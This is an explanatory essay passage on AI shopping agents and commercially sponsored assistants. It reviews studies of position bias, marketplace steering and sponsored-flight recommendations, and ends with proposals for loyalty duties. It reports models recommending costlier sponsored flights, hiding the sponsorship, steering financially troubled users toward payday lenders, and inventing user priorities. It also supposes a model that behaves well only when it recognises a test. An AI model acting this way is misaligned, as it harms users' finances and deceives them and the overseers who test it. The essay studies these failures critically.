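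A bad record makes people more suspicious of an AI. In a fourth experiment, with 601 participants, some read that the checker had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. They gave the AI a score of 4.84 for ulterior motives, compared with 2.89 among those who had read nothing about its past. A human with the same bad record scored higher, at 5.34. The record in the experiment was the AI's own, whereas the accusations in Albania concern the people who built Diella. Someone who thinks of Diella as separate from AKSHI may therefore still trust it after hearing about the investigation.

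## Shopping agents and assistants whose provider is paid by sellers

Suppose a woman's washing machine breaks down and she tells an AI assistant to buy a new one. If she shopped for herself, she might pick one of the first machines on the page, or hurry because a badge showed only two left. An agent that compared every machine could spare her these mistakes, but the company that runs it may earn money from sellers, through advertising or a commission on each sale.

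A shopping agent can correct a shopper's errors and still fail to serve her interests. If sellers pay its provider, the agent could search carefully and choose the product that earns the provider the most. Even an agent with no sponsor could carelessly buy her a poor product.

### Errors without a sponsor

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested agents in a mock online shop without telling them to favour any seller. Each agent saw eight similar products in two rows of four and had to pick one for a typical person. The researchers shuffled the products' positions and randomly varied their prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges to measure how much each affected the agents' choices.

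In the simplest tests, the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper. When the discount was 1%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o about 25%. The newer GPT-4.1 still missed small discounts about 9% of the time. Agents made fewer mistakes when the discount was larger.

For the randomised tests, the researchers used a logit model, which gives each product a score and makes the agent more likely to choose products with higher scores. If a change adds *β* to the score of a product that the agent would choose with probability *p*, the new probability is

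*p*e^*β* / (1 − *p* + *p*e^*β*).

The table applies this to a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The last two rows are calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 points higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
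| Move from bottom row to top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Same move, with "Sponsored" label | 25% | 20% | 11% |

The agents were less likely to choose products labeled "Sponsored". But sellers pay for sponsorship mainly to get a better position, and with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, the better position raised a product's chance of being chosen far more than the label lowered it. With either model, a product that moved to the top row could roughly double its price without losing sales. The agents were also more likely to choose products the shop endorsed, although a shop can endorse whichever products earn it the most.

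Telling the agents to ignore a product's position barely reduced its effect on their choices. The effect persisted when they received a ranked list of product data instead of a web page. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top, so a buyer can't learn an agent's biases once and allow for them afterwards.

Agents can be just as hasty when they negotiate. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mainly by Microsoft researchers, in which customers' agents deal with agents for restaurants or building contractors. An order is worth twice its average price to a customer if it meets all her requirements, and nothing otherwise. If the average price is $10, she gains $8 from a suitable $12 offer and $11 from a suitable $9 one, but loses $12 if she pays that much at a restaurant without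 the parking she needs.

When the market showed agents the three best-matching businesses, the strongest models came close to the largest possible total gain for customers. But every model favoured the first offer it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. A restaurant could therefore win more business by replying faster than by lowering its prices. Lengthening the list of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

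People also favour products at the top of the page, so an agent could share this bias and still be an improvement. Wadi and Ma (2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five language models with data on human shoppers. The agents searched more widely, and a low ranking reduced their chance of inspecting a product less than it reduced people's. Position affected the agents' final choices mainly when they used little reasoning effort. A good agent may therefore correct some of the washing-machine buyer's impatience. But reasoning costs the provider money, so even a provider with no sponsors has some reason to accept a quicker, worse choice.

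### A marketplace that steers the agent

Nobody arranged the pages in these tests to mislead the agent, but real marketplaces often profit more from some products than from others. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) uses nine simulated marketplaces and requests that exactly one product satisfies best. Each marketplace has a neutral version and a version that promotes other products through eight common sales techniques, none of which involves a false statement. The techniques include sponsored slots, rankings that bury some products, and costs that appear only late in the purchase.

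Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6% of the time in neutral marketplaces and 17.3% of the time in marketplaces that steered them away from it. The products and prices were the same in both, so the steering caused the difference. These figures don't measure how often agents fail on real websites, because the researchers used all eight steering techniques at once and always steered agents away from the best product. Still, one technique could have a large effect on its own. In the simulated general store, adding sponsored placement reduced how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product from 100% to 63.3%.

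A sponsored slot made agents more likely to buy a product, not only more likely to look at it. In one test, agents looked at an inferior product in 45 of 60 attempts and never bought it. After the researchers moved it to a sponsored slot near the top, agents looked at it in all 60 attempts and bought it in 48.

With about 70 products, more reasoning raised GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate against all eight techniques from 51.7% to 90.0%. With 2,112 products, the same model at high reasoning effort succeeded 90% of the time in the neutral store but never in the steered store. In all 50 attempts in the steered store, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought an acceptable product.

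The agents also acted on priorities that users had not expressed. Li and colleagues asked for laptops that were both light and long-lasting, and varied which quality the request mentioned first. Among the laptops it had looked at, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best one for the first-mentioned quality in 45 of 50 attempts with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. Its explanation was that the user wanted to prioritise that quality, although the user had never said so. The agent took its priority from the word order, so it didn't reflect anyone's real preference, unlike the choice of a human surrogate who projects their own preferences onto a patient.

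Much of this can be fixed. The researchers made the agent write down the request before browsing and gave it a tool to check, before paying, that it had searched enough and settled the relevant facts. These changes raised its success rate in the large store from 0% to 80%, while simply telling it to behave this way raised the rate to 13.3%. The full method more than doubled the running time in the smaller store, so a provider has to be willing to pay for the extra time.

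That willingness is doubtful if the provider also runs the shop. ProMarket points out that shoppers used to get search results, endorsements and marketplace rankings from fairly separate sources, and could decide how far to trust each. An assistant such as Amazon's Rufus combines advice with the shop. Amazon would gain little from an assistant that gave no weight to Amazon's sponsored slots.

### Telling the assistant to favour a sponsor

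A provider can also ask its assistant to favour whoever pays. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* with an assistant for a flight-booking company that earned commissions from certain airlines. The assistant's instructions encouraged it to favour those airlines but did not require it to. It had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored flight at nearly twice the price.

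Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. Even when the user could afford only the cheaper flight, they recommended the expensive one 21.4% of the time.

The researchers then varied the user's wealth and the commission rate. They modelled the log-odds that the assistant would recommend the sponsored flight as

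*α* + *β*(*c*₁ − *c*₂)/*w* + *γrc*₂,

where *c*₁ is the price of the cheaper flight, *c*₂ the price of the sponsored one, *w* the user's wealth and *r* the commission rate. Here *α* measures a general leaning towards the sponsor, *β* concern for the user's money and *γ* concern for the company's income. Most models took account of the user's wealth, but their response to the commission was less consistent, perhaps because some already recommended the sponsored flight so often that they had little room to increase. A salesman on commission would presumably push harder for 20% than for 1%. The models behaved more like a clerk who has heard which airlines the boss likes.

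In another experiment, the user asked to book a specific unsponsored flight. Many models still brought up a sponsored alternative, and on average they did not disclose the sponsorship in 65% of those cases. Claude 4.5 Opus rarely favoured the sponsor in the first experiment, but it did not disclose the sponsorship in at least 95% of the cases where it mentioned the alternative. The researchers found no false statements about the flights.

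In the most worrying test, a user was in financial trouble and the assistant had instructions to promote payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested a payday lender, while every other model did so more than 60% of the time.

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the models were only following instructions and that the results don't show ChatGPT or any other real assistant steering its users. It adds that the cheapest flight isn't always the best and that users never asked about sponsorship. The post is right about real assistants, but Claude's refusal to promote the lenders shows that a model can receive such an instruction and still protect the user. Users also had no reason to suspect a sponsorship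 deal, so the fact that they didn't ask about one is a weak defence.

The experiments matter mainly because they show that a provider could make an agent act against a user's interests with only a few sentences of instructions that the user never sees. An obedient agent will cheat for a user who asks it to, but here the company wrote the instructions, so the agent's obedience worked against the user.

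One easy defence for buyers is to ask for a neutral comparison table first. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight experiment with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two from OpenAI. Asking for the table cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero in the OpenAI models. This works because the model has both prices and must put them side by side. It would not help if the provider left the cheaper flight out of the data, and people who trust an assistant may not think to ask.

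### How people respond to a chatbot that sells

A biased recommendation harms buyers only if they follow it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick one 20% of the time.

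| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot with instructions to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

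The accuracy figures score people who noticed no promotion as zero. Placing sponsored books first in the chat made little difference, but when the chatbot argued for them, people chose them nearly three times as often as on the search page. The warning and labels helped people notice the promotion, but the fall in sponsored choices, from 61.2% to 55.5%, could easily be due to chance.

It is less clear that the persuasion left people worse off. Afterwards, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead, and *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) found no significant decline in the share who kept it. After participants learned which books the researchers had promoted, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were about as good as the rest. In a real market, the firms that can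 pay the most for promotion may be those with the highest profit margins, so buyers could lose more money.

### Advertising in assistants in late 2026

Google extended advertising to the AI summaries in its search results in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to Maier and colleagues. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) reports ad counts across five shopping categories in ChatGPT, Google's AI summaries and Google's conversational AI Mode. In late November, *Microsoft Advertising Ads In Copilot* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that Microsoft shows ads in some users' Copilot answers.

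*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines the ads that ChatGPT shows on its free and low-cost plans. Osmundson (2026) explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a specialised language model infers what the user wants from several turns of conversation, and the system then runs an auction and places the ads.

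OpenAI says it keeps ads separate from ChatGPT's answers. The marketing company Goodie quotes David Dugan, who runs OpenAI's advertising business, as describing the company's principles as "answer independence, privacy, and user control". Goodie also says the ads appear below the answer, not inside it. If that separation holds, ChatGPT's ads are much more like Salvi and colleagues' neutral placement than their persuading chatbot, and probably have a modest effect on what people buy.

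In September 2025, OpenAI also announced Instant Checkout, a way to buy products inside ChatGPT. It said that merchants would pay a small fee on each purchase and that the fee would not influence which products ChatGPT showed.

These promises are hard for outsiders to check. Users can see whether an ad sits below the answer, but not whether the company trained or instructed the model to praise products whose sellers pay the company. Even a company that keeps its promises earns more when conversations turn to shopping, so it has a reason to build an assistant that brings up shopping.

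### The record of human advisers on commission

Financial advisers and insurance agents have long worked under similar incentives. In *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained people to advisers, posing as clients with different investments. The advisers often encouraged clients who were chasing recent high returns, a common mistake, and recommended funds with higher fees to clients who already had cheap, well-diversified investments. An adviser with a conflict of interest may thus correct clients' mistakes that cost the adviser money and leave or encourage the profitable ones. A sponsored assistant might likewise talk a buyer out of an unsponsored washing machine with poor reviews, but not out of an extended warranty she doesn't need.

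The usual remedy is disclosure, which has a poor record. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested it in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar they had seen only briefly from a distance, with advice from someone who had studied it closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. Participants discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the exaggeration.

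Advisers can also move to products that the rules don't cover. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, studied life insurance agents in India, who mostly recommended unsuitable policies that paid them high commissions. After the authorities required agents to disclose their commission on one kind of policy, agents turned to others that paid well and didn't require disclosure.

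A language model doesn't feel licensed to exaggerate after giving a warning, so this part of the problem may not apply to AI assistants. The buyer's part apparently does, since more than half of Salvi and colleagues' participants still chose a sponsored book after a warning. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes that users should be able to distinguish sponsored influence from what the system would otherwise have said, but explains that payment could alter the assistant's own wording and choice of products without producing a separate advertisement to label. A buyer would learn almost nothing about the washing machine she is considering from a notice that "some answers may reflect commercial relationships".

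### Requiring loyalty

A stronger remedy is to remove the conflict. In *AI Loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) call a system loyal to the degree that it is designed to minimise conflicts of interest, make the rest transparent and put users' interests first. They think market pressure might encourage companies to build such systems, but also consider regulation. Lawmakers could go further and impose a duty of loyalty on providers like a trustee's, which would let a buyer challenge a purchase her agent made for a sponsor's benefit.

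Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* applies the law and economics of human agents to AI agents. People who hire an agent usually rely on incentives, monitoring and penalties to keep the agent loyal. Kolt doubts these will work well on AI agents, which make huge numbers of decisions very quickly and in ways people can't easily interpret. A buyer could review an agent's purchase of one washing machine, but a bias toward sellers who pay the provider might show up only across 10,000 purchases.

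The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* anticipates the objection that these systems are too complex for any company to guarantee their loyalty. It argues that a company that cannot ensure its agents act in good faith has a reason not to deploy them, rather than a reason to be spared regulation. This goes too far if it means that an agent must never err, since every agent in these tests had some bias. But distinguishing bias from conflict of interest answers much of the companies' objection. A regulator can look for a conflict in the provider's contracts, its hidden instructions and the rewards it used in training, without understanding how the model works. Detecting bias requires testing, and CAVEAT suggests a method. A regulator could give an agent the same request and products with and without a sponsor, and compare what it buys.

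Such a test could miss a provider that recognised the test and behaved well only during it, or one that changed the model afterwards. Regulators could reduce both problems by randomly sampling real purchases and requiring providers to keep records of their instructions.

A loyal agent can also be incompetent. It might accept the first offer too quickly, so that the buyer overpays even though the agent wasn't favoring the seller. Human agents owe a separate legal duty of care that covers such failures, and buyers would need some equivalent for software.

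A perfectly loyal agent could harm other people. It might order three washing machines and return two at the sellers' expense, or invent a scratch to get a partial refund. Kolt therefore wants designers to consider the interests of people other than the user. Human agents already work under such limits. A lawyer, for example, must be loyal to a client but may not lie to the court. For shopping agents, though, the provider would probably write the limits, and a provider that earns money from sellers could make them too broad. For example, it could ban not only false refund claims, to protect honest shops, but also "excessive" complaints, which might stop the agent from pursuing a refund the seller owes.
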